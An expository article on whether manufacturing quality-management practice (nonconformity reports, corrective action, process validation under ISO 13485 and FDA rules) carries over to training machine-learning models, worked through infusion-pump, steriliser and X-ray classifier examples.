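# Manufacturing quality management applied to the training of machine-learning models

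## Quality management and model training in outline

Quality management is the work an organisation does to make its products meet stated requirements, and to correct itself when they do not. Factories have practised it in roughly its present form since the 1920s, and regulators in many countries require it of medical device manufacturers. An organisation's documented procedures for quality management make up its quality management system (QMS). When a product falls short of a requirement, the central routine of a QMS is to record the failure, find and remove its cause, and check some months later that the problem has not returned.

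A chatbot may invent a court case, and a program that reads X-rays may miss a fracture. Organisations that train such machine-learning models may be able to handle these failures as a factory handles defects, with nonconformity reports, root-cause analysis and corrective action. The maker of the X-ray program already has to use these procedures, because the program is legally a medical device. Some practitioners still doubt that the procedures mean much when the product came from a partly random search through millions or billions of numbers.

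### The vocabulary

The terms come from two standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 9000 defines the vocabulary for all industries, and ISO 13485 specifies what a medical-device maker's QMS must contain. Device regulators and manufacturers together wrote the Global Harmonization Task Force's *Guidance on corrective action and preventive action and related QMS processes* (2010), which reproduces the central definitions from the 2005 edition of ISO 9000 and explains how to apply them.

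A requirement is a stated need or expectation used to judge a product or process. A nonconformity (some companies write "nonconformance") is a failure to meet a requirement. It need not be harmful or surprising. A pump that runs 6% fast is nonconforming if its specification allows 5%, but not if it allows 10%. The requirement need not concern the product. The Task Force's running example is a research report missing a supplier's name and number. A manufacturer can grant a concession, which is permission to use or release something that does not conform.

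A "defect" is narrower than a "nonconformity": it is a nonconformity related to an intended or specified use. The European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Defect* includes ISO's warning that the distinction has legal connotations, particularly for product liability.

A correction eliminates a detected nonconformity, for instance by rework. A corrective action eliminates its cause so that it does not recur. In *Corrective and Preventive Actions*, a training talk for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Tartal illustrates the difference with a misspelled word on a slide. Retyping the word is a correction, while adding a spell-check to the process for preparing slides is a corrective action. A colleague who hears about the misspelling and adopts the spell-check before making any slides has taken a preventive action, which eliminates the cause of a nonconformity that has not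 happened yet.

The procedure for getting from a detected problem to a checked remedy is usually called CAPA, for corrective and preventive action. The Task Force avoids the acronym because people had taken it to mean that every corrective action needs a preventive one. In this literature, "retraining" means training the operators again, not the model. As an auditor, Tartal grew suspicious of companies that repeatedly prescribed it, since this suggested that nobody had found the cause.

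A root cause is a cause whose removal would prevent a nonconformity from recurring. ISO notes that a nonconformity can have more than one cause, and the Task Force tells investigators to expect several and not to stop early. It allows them to stop when removing the causes found so far would correct about 80% of the effects, because they have then probably found the ones that matter.

Common-cause variation is the variation a stable process always shows. Special-cause variation comes from an identifiable change, such as a worn tool or a new batch of plastic. Engineers distinguish the two with a control chart, which plots measurements over time with limits drawn on it. Process validation is evidence that a process consistently produces output that meets requirements. Manufacturers need it when nobody can fully check the output afterwards. For example, testing whether the contents of a package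 are sterile means opening it, which ends their sterility.

### An infusion pump, from complaint to check

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Its main requirement is easy to write down, since the volume delivered must stay within some percentage of the volume set. A pump that delivers too much is nonconforming, and depending on the drug, the overdose can kill the patient.

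In 2019, BD, the American maker of the Alaris pump, was recalling pump modules made between April 2011 and June 2017 because of this fault. The FDA put the recall in Class I, its most serious category.

To make sure problems are detected, the Task Force wants the manufacturer to choose in advance which data to watch, such as complaints, returned products, service reports and inspection results, and to set the thresholds for investigating a problem. The manufacturer should investigate an allegation of death or serious injury at once. For a lesser problem, it can do nothing, correct the fault, correct it and investigate, or investigate without correcting because it does not yet know what the correction would be. A threshold can be a rate. In Tartal's example, a company knows from process validation that it normally rejects 5% of its units. If the rate rises to 10%, something in the process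 has changed and the company should find out what. In BD's case, the signal included reports to the FDA, several of which described serious injuries.

Correction comes next, and may have to start before anyone knows the cause. A company can stop shipments, quarantine stock or send a warning. BD told hospitals to inspect their pumps and take any damaged ones out of service, and began scheduling replacements for the faulty part.

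The part was the bezel, a plastic assembly with posts that could break off. BD's investigation found that the process for making the bezel had weakened the plastic, which then weakened further with age. With broken posts, the pump could let fluid run freely, deliver too much or too little, or stop delivering it. BD was also running a separate recall for unintended delivery and over-infusion, caused by the tubing in certain disposable infusion sets. The tubing wall varied in thickness, so the pump did not close the tube completely. Sorting complaints by symptom alone would have grouped the two faults together.

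Replacing bezels in hospitals is a correction, even across thousands of pumps, while the corrective action is the change that stops the factory from making more weak bezels. BD reported that the fault affected no pump made after June 2017, but did not say what had changed in production. The Task Force wants companies to verify, before putting a corrective action into effect, that it removes the root cause, covers all the affected products, and brings no new risk. In Tartal's example, the presenter discovers that the spell-check has been changing correct words, so it fails the last of these tests.

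The final step is the effectiveness check. The company gathers data for a period after the change and compares them with a criterion it set beforehand. If the action has not worked, it reopens the investigation. The Alaris case shows why this check is needed. In July 2025 the old fault reappeared. BD (2025) had learned from complaints that customers and outside repairers were fitting spare bezels from the recalled production. Any pump might have received one, so the new recall covered every Alaris pump module, including those that had left the factory with sound bezels. BD associated the recall with serious injury and patient death. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the factory had started making defective bezels again, but old ones were still in stock as spares. The Task Force's list of data to monitor includes spare-parts usage, down to the batch number of each part.

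Failures of this kind are common enough that any comparison with model training should use factories as they actually operate. Medmarc's *FDA QSR to QMSR* (2026), a set of slides for the device industry, lists corrective action as the clause the FDA cites second most often, with 45 citations, after production planning with 71. NSF's *Why CAPA Keeps Failing and What Strong Organizations Do Differently* describes a manufacturer that found water in its resin, traced it to a hole in a pipe, replaced the pipe and closed the file without asking why the pipe had a hole. NSF sells training in corrective and preventive action (CAPA) and so has an interest in finding the practice poor, but the manufacturer clearly mistook a correction for a corrective action.

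### Where the procedures came from

According to MacTutor, an archive of the history of mathematics, Western Electric, which made telephone equipment for the Bell system, learned around 1920 that continually adjusting a process to compensate for departures from the average could make the output more variable. The company needed to know when to adjust a machine and when to leave it alone, and it gave the problem to Walter Shewhart. NIST, the US standards institute, dates Shewhart's first control chart to a memorandum of 16 May 1924; a book followed in 1931. The statistician W. Edwards Deming developed these methods further and greatly influenced Japanese industry after the Second World War. ISO published a general standard for quality management, ISO 9001, in 1987. ANSI's *First Full Revision of ISO 9001 in a Decade Now Available* (2026) announced the newest edition on 16 September 2026.

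Medical devices had their own rules before then. According to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026), the agency issued its first manufacturing rule for devices in 1978 and revised it in 1996, adding design controls and drawing on the 1994 edition of ISO 9001. Since 2 February 2026, the US rule has incorporated ISO 13485:2016 by reference, which makes this international standard binding on anyone who makes finished devices for the American market. Under the rule, in the eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), a device is legally "adulterated" if its maker fails to comply. The rule's definition of a component includes software, and its definition of a lot covers devices of a single "software version" made under essentially the same conditions.

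The rule also takes its definitions from the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, which ISO's *Quality management* (2026) has already replaced, so US law keeps the older definitions for now. In *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), a page of answers to manufacturers, the FDA commits to reviewing any future revision of ISO 13485 and to amending the rule, if needed, through formal rulemaking. It also confirms that inspectors may now read internal audits and management reviews, which they could not do under the old rule.

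The FDA requires a company that sells a trained model for reading X-rays to have a working corrective and preventive action (CAPA) procedure. The company may also ask the agency to authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists future modifications to the model and describes how the company will make and test each one. A company whose chatbot drafts office letters has no obligations to the FDA, but a European standard, EN 18286, extends quality management to AI providers outside medicine.

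### How a model is trained

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A large language model has billions of them. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A program searches for the weights, using data and a measure of error called the loss.

For a language model the loss on a passage is the average of −ln *p* over its tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum. At *p* = 0.5 the token adds 0.69, and at *p* = 0.01 it adds 4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most. The program draws a small batch of examples, works out how the loss on that batch would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

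*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × (gradient of the loss on this batch)

The gradient is the list of those sensitivities, one for each weight, and *η* is a small number called the learning rate. The program repeats the step many thousands of times. A training run is one execution of the whole procedure. During the run, the program saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which engineers can test, resume training from or release as the product.

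Large language models are trained in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples that people have chosen, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs instead of copying a target text, a human judge or another program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. An X-ray classifier may need only one stage, on images that doctors have labelled. Developers then run evaluations, which sample a model's outputs and score them. The result is usually a rate, such as 93% correct, rather than a verdict on any single output.

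Chance affects training in four places. Two of them are the weights, which start at random values, and the order of the data, which the program shuffles, determining which examples share a batch and which come late. Both depend on a seed, a number that fixes the run's random choices, so an engineer who reuses the seed reproduces both.

Two training runs with the same random seed can still give different results, because the seed does not control the hardware's arithmetic. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In double precision, for example, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, while 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0. Chips that do thousands of sums in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time. The differences are tiny at first, but they can grow because each training step starts from the result of the one before. Engineers can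 force a fixed order, but this usually slows training somewhat.

The last source of chance comes after training. A language model outputs probabilities for the next token, and the program that runs it normally picks the token at random according to those probabilities. The same weights can therefore give a correct answer to a question on one run and a wrong answer on another.

### The case against the transfer

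The Task Force includes a worked example of a problem being fixed successfully. An inspector finds that two of 30 devices are too rough, measuring 67 and 38 microinches against a limit of 32. Investigators trace the roughness to one lot of tubing, which the supplier had mixed with tubing for another customer. The root cause is a poor procedure for clearing the line between jobs. The supplier adds the missing steps, and some months later someone searches the production records to confirm that rejects for surface finish have fallen to zero.

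A sceptic can point to what made this possible and deny that training has any of it. The argument has four premises:

1. An inspector can report a nonconformity only against a written requirement, and nobody has written requirements for most of what a large model does.
2. Evidence about a process carries over to its next output only if the process is repeatable, and two training runs with the same settings can end in different weights.
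3. Root-cause analysis needs causes that investigators can separate, and a learned behaviour comes from the whole of the data and every step of the run.
4. Corrective action needs a local fix, and further training moves weights on which all the model's other behaviours depend.

If the premises hold, a developer who copies a factory's procedures will produce the same kinds of records without gaining the control that the procedures give the factory. One premise might be enough to support this conclusion. But each premise combines a claim about factories with a claim about training, and the claims about factories are easy to overstate.

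Manufacturing quality management allows for variation, although ISO, in the 2015 edition of its vocabulary, promised "consistent and predictable results" from well-managed processes. Shewhart developed his chart because no two telephone parts came out alike, and the US definition of a lot requires uniform quality only "within specified limits". The Task Force lists inherent process variability among the possible causes of a nonconformity. Some factory faults also affect only a fraction of units. In one of NSF's cases, an engineer blamed a spring for injector pens that were too hard to push, until someone noticed that only 25% of the pens had the problem, which the spring could not explain. The premise that training is not repeatable enough therefore has to mean that it varies too much, or in ways that nobody can characterise, and this has to be tested by measurement.

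The claim about causes is also too strong. Factory investigators do not expect a single cause, and the Task Force asks them to describe the combined conditions behind an effect. They do need at least one cause whose removal makes a difference they can check. The sceptic's point about written requirements is stronger, because measurement can settle whether a surface exceeds 32 microinches, while two careful people can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was helpful. But the Task Force expected that makers of new technology would find it hard to set thresholds at the start, and advised them to set provisional ones and revise them as data came in.

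Local fixes seem the hardest of the four for a developer to supply. Factory engineers verify a remedy before adopting it because remedies have side effects, but they can usually list what a changed part touches. A new bezel touches the pump's door and tubing and cannot alter the battery alarm. Fine-tuning a model to stop it from inventing court cases adjusts the same weights that the model uses to translate French and do arithmetic, and no drawing shows which of those abilities will change.

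## Whether training is design or production

BD blamed the broken Alaris bezels on how the factory made them. A part's design can be good even when thousands of the parts are weak. With a trained model, however, an investigator has no sound units to compare with the faulty ones, because a training run makes one set of weights and the company copies it exactly.

ISO 13485 has separate rules for design and production. Under clause 7.3, on design, a manufacturer writes down what the device must do, produces drawings or code, checks these against the written requirements and users' needs, and hands the finished design over to the factory. Clause 7.5 covers production and service, where the aim is to make every unit match the design. The FDA's inspection programme, in force since February 2026, makes the same division, with software validation under design and development and process validation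 under production. A company bringing model training into its quality management system has to decide whether to treat it as design, as production, or as partly each.

### What counts as one unit

Suppose a company trains one X-ray classifier and installs it in 500 hospitals, where it reads ten million images a year. The company has made one product, 500, or ten million, depending on whether one counts trained models, installed copies, or image readings.

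If the unit is the installed copy, there are 500 identical units. A technician can confirm a copy of the weights file by computing a checksum, a short number that will almost certainly change if any part of the file changes. Most of a factory's sampling methods are then unnecessary, because all 500 copies would give the same answer for the same image. A file can still be damaged, or nobody may have replaced an old version. Copies can also give slightly different answers if hospitals run them on different chips, or if the company compresses the weights to save memory, so the company still has to test the installed system. Because the copies are identical, they share every fault. A classifier that misses a certain hairline fracture misses it in all 500 hospitals, whereas a weak bezel endangers only the patient attached to that pump.

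Statistical methods apply again if the company counts each answer as a product. It can sample the ten million readings, some of which are wrong, estimate an error rate and plot it over time. But the model is then a machine on the production line, and training is how the company built that machine rather than part of production. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025) treats deep-learning systems that inspect medical devices in factories this way. It applies the usual steps for qualifying factory equipment to the installed system, including a calibration from pixels to millimetres.

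If the unit of production is the set of weights, the company produces only one unit. It can test that unit as thoroughly as a shipyard tests a ship, but it cannot tell from one result whether the process is consistent.

Finally, the unit could be the training run. The population is then every run the company could have made with the same data and settings. These runs would differ somewhat, so one can ask what share of them would yield an acceptable model. Process validation needs a population like this. But the customer receives the model from only one run. A developer may do five runs and ship the best one, and the results of the other four don't affect a patient whose X-ray goes through that model.

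All of this depends on the weights staying fixed after release. A paper in the proceedings volume *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) studies the idea of automating the validation of medical devices that keep learning and optimising their performance in use. If each hospital's copy learned from that hospital's patients, the 500 copies would become 500 different products, and testing one would provide little information about the rest.

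### The argument for design

The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) argues that software quality is a matter of design quality. Manufacturing software means copying it, and the copies are easy to make and verify. The hard part is getting the original to meet its specifications. The agency concluded that the vast majority of software problems come from errors in design and development. Newer FDA guidance replaces the document's section on software used in production and supplements the rest, so this reasoning remains current.

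The distinction between design faults and production faults carries over to models easily. Suppose a classifier misses fractures in children because all its training images came from adults. Every copy of the model has the fault. The company followed its training recipe exactly, and a second run would very probably produce the same fault. The remedy is to change the recipe, which is a design change in any ordinary sense. American product liability law draws a similar line. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

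The daily work around training also looks like design. Engineers train a model, score it on data they held back (the "validation set", which is unrelated to process validation), adjust the settings and train again. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) classes this as part of designing the algorithm. It also criticizes such scoring for having few links to the operating constraints in the product's specification.

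Design control starts from written requirements, which is a problem for learned models. Santhanam (2020), in *Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems*, treats AI as a software component but notes that a learned function has no specification at design time, because it comes from the data. Traditional software engineering assumes that somebody knows what each component should do before anyone builds it. For a fracture detector, nobody can write the rule from pixels to diagnosis, which is why the company trained a model.

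The company can still use design control. It can require the classifier to find 95% of fractures, in patients over two years old, on images from named scanners, and test a candidate model against that. But it loses the more detailed requirements that would normally sit below these. In ordinary device software, the FDA expects manufacturers to trace every software requirement back to something the whole system must do, and a model has no parts that correspond to these smaller requirements.

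One could also object that nobody designed the weights, since engineers chose the data, the architecture and the settings, and a program computed the weights. According to *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021), regulators generally regard a medical machine-learning system as software, large parts of which other software has generated from data, and they scrutinise the data, the training procedure and the finished model. A compiler also generates software, by turning a programmer's text into instructions for the chip, and nobody classifies compiling as manufacturing. The comparison is limited, because a compiler has to preserve the meaning of the text it translates, and engineers can check whether it did. Training starts from examples, so there is no such text to check the model against.

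### The argument for production

A training run sounds a lot like manufacturing when it is described without the word "software". Workers load material into equipment, set the controls and start an automatic process that may run for hours or months. They end up with an object whose properties they cannot fully examine.

Clause 7.5.6 of ISO 13485 requires process validation when the manufacturer cannot verify the results. In the FDA's *MDSAP*, a training module for auditors, Lewandowski-Walker says the requirement also applies when the manufacturer could verify the results but does not.

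The Global Harmonization Task Force's *Quality Management Systems* (2004) gives a short decision tree for whether to validate a process. If the manufacturer can verify the output, and verification alone would remove any unacceptable risk at a reasonable cost, it checks the output and keeps the process under control. Otherwise it validates the process, or redesigns the product or process so that the output can be verified. The Task Force lists sterilisation, heat treatment, plating and plastic injection moulding as processes to validate, while inspection may be enough for manual cutting or wiring harnesses. Heat treatment is a fairly close parallel to training. It changes the internal structure of a steel part, and the direct way to measure the part's strength is to break it. Testing a model does not destroy it, but no test set covers more than a tiny fraction of the inputs that users will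 supply.

Production controls also catch some faults that have little to do with design. A disk may fail, causing the training program to read a tenth of the data twice. A chip may return wrong sums for a week, or someone may load last month's labels. In each case the recipe is sound, and carrying it out correctly would fix the problem. Factories have routines for such faults: incoming checks on raw material, calibration of equipment, and a record for every batch.

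Still, training does not count as production just because nobody can fully check a model. Clause 7.5.6 applies only to processes for production and service, so training must already be classed as production for the clause to apply. Ordinary software is just as hard to check. The FDA wrote in 2002 that testing alone typically cannot verify that software is complete and correct, and concluded that companies should control *development* more tightly. It also told manufacturers not to confuse managing software validation with process validation. The agency said that it and the industry had spent many years trying to define software validation in the terms used for process validation.

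A more workable answer is to treat the training recipe as design and the training run as production. The recipe is the choice of data, architecture and settings, and each run produces a lot of one. A fault that would recur in a faithful rerun comes from the recipe, and one that would disappear comes from that run. Some faults fit neither description well because they depend partly on chance, such as a fault that appears in three reruns out of ten. The company then needs to know how often the recipe produces the fault, and process validation is the established method for finding out.

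### Process validation, with a steriliser as the example

Before starting, the manufacturer writes a protocol that sets out which characteristics to measure, on how many units, and what result counts as a pass. The work then has three stages. The Global Harmonization Task Force describes them in general terms, but they are easiest to follow using a steam steriliser as an example.

Installation qualification is the process of verifying that equipment is installed correctly. Engineers check the wiring and the steam supply, calibrate the thermometers and pressure gauges, and file the manuals and maintenance schedule. Test runs at the supplier's factory can help but are usually not enough.

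In operational qualification, engineers vary temperature, time and load to find the range within which the product still meets every requirement under the worst conditions they expect in production. For a steriliser, this includes finding the spot in the chamber that steam reaches last. Engineers use the results to set the control limits for routine work and the action levels at which an operator has to step in.

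Performance qualification tests whether the process keeps producing acceptable output under normal conditions. Engineers repeat the process often enough to get meaningful results and determine its normal range of variation. A sample can pass inspection even when the process will make some parts outside the limits, as the Task Force's figures for a wire-cutting operation illustrate. The wires should be 100 cm long, give or take 5 cm, and all 12 in a sample are within tolerance, ranging from 96.4 to 103.4 cm. Their standard deviation is 2.06 cm, so if the lengths follow a normal curve, the process will spread over roughly 94 to 106 cm and about 1.5% of wires will fall outside the limits.

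In sterilisation, the requirement is itself a probability. The FDA's *Submission and Review of Sterility Information in Premarket Notification (510(k)) Submissions* (2024) sets a "sterility assurance level" of 10⁻⁶ for most devices labelled sterile, meaning at most one chance in a million that a living microorganism remains on the device. For devices that touch only intact skin, the FDA recommends 10⁻³.

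A manufacturer cannot show by inspection that fewer than one device in a million is non-sterile. If each device fails with probability *p*, then *n* devices all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below one in a million, the manufacturer would need (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, so *n* must be about three million. All three million devices would have to be sterile, and the test would destroy them.

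Engineers instead measure the process where they can and extrapolate. Under constant conditions, a steriliser kills roughly the same fraction of the surviving microbes in every minute, so the number alive after time *t* is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × 10^(−*t*/*D*)

where *N*₀ is the starting number and *D* is the time needed to kill 90% of them. The engineers place a million spores of a very resistant bacterium at the hardest spot to sterilise. In the "half-cycle" method, they find an exposure that leaves none of the spores alive, which takes at least six tenfold reductions or so. They then double the exposure for production. Twelve tenfold reductions turn a million spores into 10⁶ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻⁶ expected survivors, and an expected number that small is practically the same as the probability that anything survived. Most products carry fewer and weaker microbes than the test strip does, so the real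 margin is usually larger.

Factories can already hold a sterilization process to a failure rate they will never observe, because they have a well-tested law of how microbes die and know which organisms are hardest to kill.

### The same steps for a training pipeline

Installation qualification applies to model training almost unchanged. A developer can check that every chip returns the right answer to a known calculation, that the software versions are the intended ones, and that the data arrive complete and in the right format. The developer can then train a small reference model and compare its loss with earlier results. These checks would catch many of the disk, chip and label faults.

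For operational qualification, the developer would vary the learning rate, the batch size and the mixture of data to find the limits within which the model still meets its requirements. This is feasible for a small classifier, but the number of settings becomes a problem with larger models because, as the Global Harmonization Task Force notes, the number of trials in a full study rises exponentially with the number of inputs. The Task Force advises running a smaller screening experiment first and keeping only the inputs that matter. A developer of large language models can do the screening on small models, but it then has to assume that the limits hold for a model a hundred times larger. The Task Force lists the transfer of a process to another facility as a reason to consider revalidation, and a hundredfold increase in model size is surely a bigger change.

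Performance qualification needs repeat runs. *Navigating the EU AI Act* recommends the Success-Run Theorem as a widely accepted way to choose a sample size when the validation allows no failures. If *n* runs all succeed, the developer can claim with confidence *C* that at least a share *R* of all such runs would succeed, where *R*ⁿ = 1 − *C*. At 95% confidence, 29 successes in a row support the claim that at least 90% of runs would be acceptable, but a company whose training run costs many millions of dollars will not do it 29 times for qualification. Three successes support a claim of only 37%, and a single success supports 5%.

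Measurements provide more information than pass/fail results. An engineer can use the accuracy of five runs to estimate an average and a spread, as with the wires, though the estimate of the spread will be rough and the conclusion will depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. The Global Harmonization Task Force also lets manufacturers base part of a validation on historical records, though it warns that pass/fail records are usually inadequate for this. It acknowledges that process development and process validation often overlap, so a developer that logs its experimental runs properly might already have some of the evidence it needs.

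Changing recipes are a bigger obstacle to validating training than the shortage of runs. Validation is worthwhile in manufacturing because the manufacturer validates a process once and then relies on that work for thousands of batches. After any change to the process, the manufacturer must consider how much validation to repeat, and even a new supplier of raw material may mean redoing parts of the operational and performance stages. A developer's next large model typically has new data, a modified architecture and newer chips, so little of the old validation would still apply. The developer also cannot assume that changes are harmless. The FDA analysed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 to software. In 192 of those, the defect was introduced by a change made after the software's first release.

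The X-ray company is in a better position. If it retrains the same classifier every quarter with the same architecture and settings, the recipe is fixed and the new images are a new batch of raw material. A run may take only hours, so twenty-nine repeats are practical. The company can use the results as long as it doesn't change the recipe and the new images resemble the old ones.

Even this company could not claim the steriliser's one-in-a-million failure rate. It would need a law linking something it can measure to failures too rare to see in testing, and a worst case to measure it on. Spores work as a worst case because microbiologists have established that they resist steam better than the microbes likely to be on the product. For X-rays, the hardest image may come from a scanner or a disease that nobody thought to include. The meaning of the rate would also depend on the unit. One unacceptable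 model per million training runs would refer to more runs than anyone will ever make, while one failure per million readings would mean about ten misread X-rays a year across the 500 hospitals.

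## Nonconformity: when a wrong output counts as a defect

If a classifier misreads ten X-rays in a year, its maker may have ten nonconformities to record, or one, or none, depending on what the maker required of the classifier. Pump makers seldom have trouble deciding what counts as a nonconformity, because they can compare any single pump's flow with its limit. Santhanam, writing at IBM, doubted that there is a simple way to decide this for a learned model.

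### Santhanam's argument

Ordinary software engineering defines a defect as behaviour that does not meet expectations. Santhanam argues that this definition fails for learned functions because they have no specification at design time and their outputs are statistical, so "there is no simple way to define a defect". For example, an image recogniser may mistake some cats for dogs within the statistical uncertainties of its algorithm.

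The premise about specifications holds only for the rule inside the model. A developer can still set requirements for the model's performance before training, just as a steel buyer can specify strength without specifying the crystal structure. Santhanam comes close to conceding this in a table of quality activities, where the question for defect management is whether the model's accuracy is adequate for the purpose. A developer can answer that only after deciding what accuracy the purpose needs.

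Calling an image recogniser "statistical" is also imprecise. With fixed weights, it gives the same picture the same answer, apart from small hardware effects, so if it mistakes a photo of a cat for a dog today, it will do so again tomorrow. The randomness comes from which pictures users send. A chatbot adds a second source of randomness, because the program samples each token from a probability distribution. A wrong answer might be its usual one or a one-in-ten-thousand accident, and an engineer has to ask the question many times to find out which.

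The weakest step in the argument is the claim that uncertainty *allows* the error. Uncertainty can explain errors and predict roughly how many there will be, but only a requirement can make them acceptable. If a plating process consistently leaves 3% of parts with too thin a coat, a customer who ordered a minimum thickness on every part can still return those parts. It remains true that a wrong output alone does not settle whether the model is defective, just as a pump that runs 6% fast cannot be judged defective without knowing its tolerance.

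Santhanam does not keep to the argument either. A later passage lists the model itself among the places where bugs can occur, and gives an unexpected output, "e.g. a cat's image identified as a dog", as evidence of such a bug. It lists overfitting, badly chosen settings and the wrong architecture as causes. The two passages can be reconciled by treating the misclassified image as a factory treats a complaint, which is a reason to investigate and may indicate a fault, but is not itself a nonconformity.

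### Requirements on items and requirements on rates

In the Global Harmonization Task Force's wire-cutting example, each wire had to measure 100 cm, give or take 5 cm. That is a requirement on items, and a 106 cm wire fails it even if the machine is running as it always does. A customer could instead accept any delivery with no more than 2% of wires outside the tolerance. The thing that conforms or fails is then the delivery, and one long wire does not decide the matter. If *A*(*x*) means that the output for input *x* is acceptable, the two forms are:

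Item requirement: *A*(*x*) is true for every *x*

Rate requirement: P(*A*(*x*)) ≥ *r*, for *x* drawn from a stated population

In a medical example of the second form, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) imagine a hospital program that forecasts dangerous drops in blood pressure (*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*). Blood pressure varies for reasons the program cannot see, so even a good program will make some wrong forecasts. Feng and colleagues call this error acceptable as long as it matches the manufacturer's specification, for instance that forecast and observed pressure differ by no more than 5 mmHg 95% of the time. A single forecast that is off by 9 mmHg is therefore not a nonconformity, though the program would fail to meet its specification if only 90% of its forecasts were within 5 mmHg.

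This answers Santhanam's puzzle about the cats, but a carelessly written rate requirement can let a bad product pass. The 95% figure does not limit how wrong the other 5% of forecasts may be, or prevent the errors from coming all at once. If the program makes a forecast every minute, 5% of a day's forecasts is 72, and all 72 could fall in the hour or so when the patient's pressure is collapsing. The maker can add limits on the largest error and on consecutive errors, but only if someone anticipates these failures.

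The population a requirement covers matters as much as the rate it sets. Feng and colleagues mention an algorithm that predicted which emergency patients were at high risk of admission to hospital, using inputs such as breathing rate and how the patient arrived. Its performance dropped when Covid-19 changed both inputs, although its weights stayed the same. If the requirement covered all arriving emergency patients, the algorithm became nonconforming in 2020. If it covered only patients like those of earlier years, the algorithm still conformed and the hospital was using it outside its specification. The effect on patients was the same in both cases, but a different organisation is responsible for the remedy in each.

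A manufacturer that chooses its own required rate could train its model, measure 91%, and then specify 90%. Meeting that specification would mean very little. The rate has to come from what the intended use requires, judged for example by the performance of doctors working without the program, and it has to be fixed before the test. Device regulation encourages this, since design control starts from users' needs and a regulator can refuse a device that meets its specification but performs too poorly to be useful.

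### Eighty-eight missed fractures

Suppose the X-ray company requires a sensitivity of at least 0.90, meaning that the classifier must find at least 90% of fractures. The company tests the classifier on 1,000 X-rays with confirmed fractures, and it misses 88.

The estimated sensitivity is 912/1,000 = 0.912, which is above the requirement. Another 1,000 X-rays would have given a slightly different figure, though. The standard error, which measures how far such estimates typically stray, is √(0.912 × 0.088/1,000), or about 0.009. The one-sided 95% lower bound is therefore

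0.912 − 1.645 × 0.009 ≈ 0.897

and this falls just short of 0.90. A classifier with a true sensitivity a hair under 0.90 would miss 88 or fewer in about 11% of such tests.

The company has shown neither that the classifier conforms nor that it doesn't. By the same formula, it would have demonstrated conformity with 85 misses or fewer and nonconformity with 117 or more; any number in between is inconclusive. More evidence could settle the question without any change to the model, since 176 misses among 2,000 fractures would give the same 0.912 with a lower bound just above 0.90.

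Engineers who measure machined parts have the same difficulty, because every gauge has some error. Under the default rule in ISO 14253-1, a standard on measuring workpieces, a supplier who claims that a part conforms must allow for measurement uncertainty, and so must a customer who claims that it does not. A requirement such as "sensitivity of at least 0.90" is likewise incomplete until it specifies who has to prove what, and with how much confidence.

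None of the 88 missed fractures is a defect under this requirement, but the patients still have broken bones and the hospital should call them back. The company can correct their reports, log the complaints and study whether the misses have something in common without declaring the model nonconforming. If it does open a nonconformity report, it will list a model version, a requirement and a test result, where a pump maker would list a serial number.

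### When one instance is too many

Some behaviour is unacceptable however rarely it occurs. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* gives an example from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, which says they should never generate sexual content involving minors. This is a requirement on each item, here each answer, so every violation is a nonconformity. Heavy use makes violations likely even when the rate is extremely low. A model that gives a billion answers a day and breaks such a rule once in ten million answers breaks it 100 times a day.

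No practical amount of testing can show that a model's rate of wrong outputs is zero. Makers of sterile medical devices likewise cannot prove that every device is sterile, so they work to a one-in-a-million probability of contamination. They do not treat that figure as an allowance. Any device found to be contaminated is nonconforming, and the maker investigates.

A developer can likewise distinguish a nonconforming answer from a nonconforming model, and has a practical reason to do so. ISO 13485 requires a manufacturer to keep nonconforming product from reaching users by mistake. A pump maker can take a bad pump off the shelf, but a bad answer has already reached the user, and every copy of the weights can produce it again. If one bad answer made the whole model nonconforming, a developer might have to withdraw every large language model it ever released. It seems more workable to record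 every bad answer as nonconforming, and the model as nonconforming when its violation rate exceeds a limit set before release. Chan proposes something close to this limit, asking developers to define a target level of adherence to their published rules.

Chan also suggests that breaking a "never" rule might trigger a faster investigation than failing to express uncertainty appropriately. Factories have long graded defects by severity. MIL-STD-105, the American military's sampling standard, divided them into critical, major and minor. Critical defects were the most serious, such as those likely to make a product dangerous to use. An incident's severity doesn't show whether it is isolated or a sign of a systemic problem, and Chan would look to the developer's overall record to help judge that.

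### A good average with a bad subgroup

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 patients were adults and 100 were children, and the 88 missed fractures were split into 48 in adults and 40 in children. The classifier would then find almost 95% of adult fractures but only 60% of children's, while its overall sensitivity would still be 0.912. If the only requirement is for overall sensitivity, the poor result for children does not violate it.

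The obvious reply is to write a requirement for each group. Kuwajima and Ishikawa (2019) reached this answer in *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, working from SQuaRE, the ISO standards for software quality. One SQuaRE measure compares the number of missing functions with the number specified. This count makes no sense for a pedestrian detector, which has a single large function that works some of the time. Kuwajima and Ishikawa propose splitting the data into partitions, such as types of pedestrian and weather conditions, and judging the detector on each. Experts in the application have to choose the partitions, and each result should come with a statement of its uncertainty because the detector may succeed and fail within the same partition. Kuwajima and Ishikawa also want the test data to contain every function in the requirements, so that a developer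 cannot pass by testing on whatever images are available.

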